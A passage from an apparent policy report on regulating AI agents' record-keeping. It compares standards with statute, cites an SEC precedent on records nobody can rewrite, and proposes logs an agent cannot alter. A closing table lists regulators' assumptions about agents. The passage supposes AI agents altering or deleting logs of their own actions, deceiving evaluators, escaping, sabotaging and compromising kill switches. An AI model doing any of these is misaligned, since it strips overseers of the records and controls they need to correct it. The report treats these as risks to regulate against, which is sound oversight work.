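For now, federal policy relies on an accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

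In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology doubts that outside testers can change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI's failure to act on the accurate warning of 27 June supports her point.

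### Standards or statute?

Legislators could leave the details of record-keeping to standards bodies, or write into law that an agent must not control the record of its own actions.

Supporters of standards argue that AI changes faster than statutes. A law passed in 2025 might reasonably have required developers to monitor reasoning traces, which became much less informative within a year. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verifiers, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Standards can also set different requirements for a bank and a small online shop.

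But standards can be late, and many are voluntary. The EU postponed its high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Voluntary guidance has had little effect on the many companies that still run agents through shared accounts.

American financial regulators have faced both problems. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers keep their records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The rule applied whether or not a voluntary standard existed, and however much a broker trusted its own staff. By 2022 the principle still held but the required format had become outdated, so the commission added an alternative, an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate any record that someone has changed or deleted.

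A law on agents could state a principle without prescribing the method. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations in late 2026 that take this approach to shutdown. According to Wiblin, they would require companies to build kill switches that their own AIs cannot compromise. A similar rule for records would require deployers of agents with consequential access to keep a log that the agent cannot alter or delete. Standards could then specify the format, the retention period and whether a small company may use its cloud provider's log. Most deployers could comply cheaply by sending each entry to a separate account.

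Such a rule would protect the log from the agent but not from the company. There is a good case for also requiring the largest developers, whose incidents can harm outsiders, to deposit hash values or copies of the log with someone they do not control. This would be excessive for a shop whose agent edits product descriptions.

The table compares what each instrument assumes about the agent.

| Instrument | Who keeps the record | Developer's internal use | Assumption about the agent |
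|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Provider and deployer | Covered for high-risk uses, but not research and testing before release | It may malfunction, or outsiders may attack it |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | Partly covered | It may deceive evaluators, escape or sabotage |
| SB 53 | Developer, which reports to the state | Covered | It may deceive its developer, but only deception that raises catastrophic risk is reportable |
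| RAISE Act | Developer, which reports to the state | Covered | Close to California's |
| NIST's SP 800-53 | The organisation, on a separate system where the stakes are high | Covered if the developer adopts it | Any user or program may misuse its access |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, with government evaluators on site | Covered before deployment | It may act in ways nobody intended, and the developer's word is not enough |
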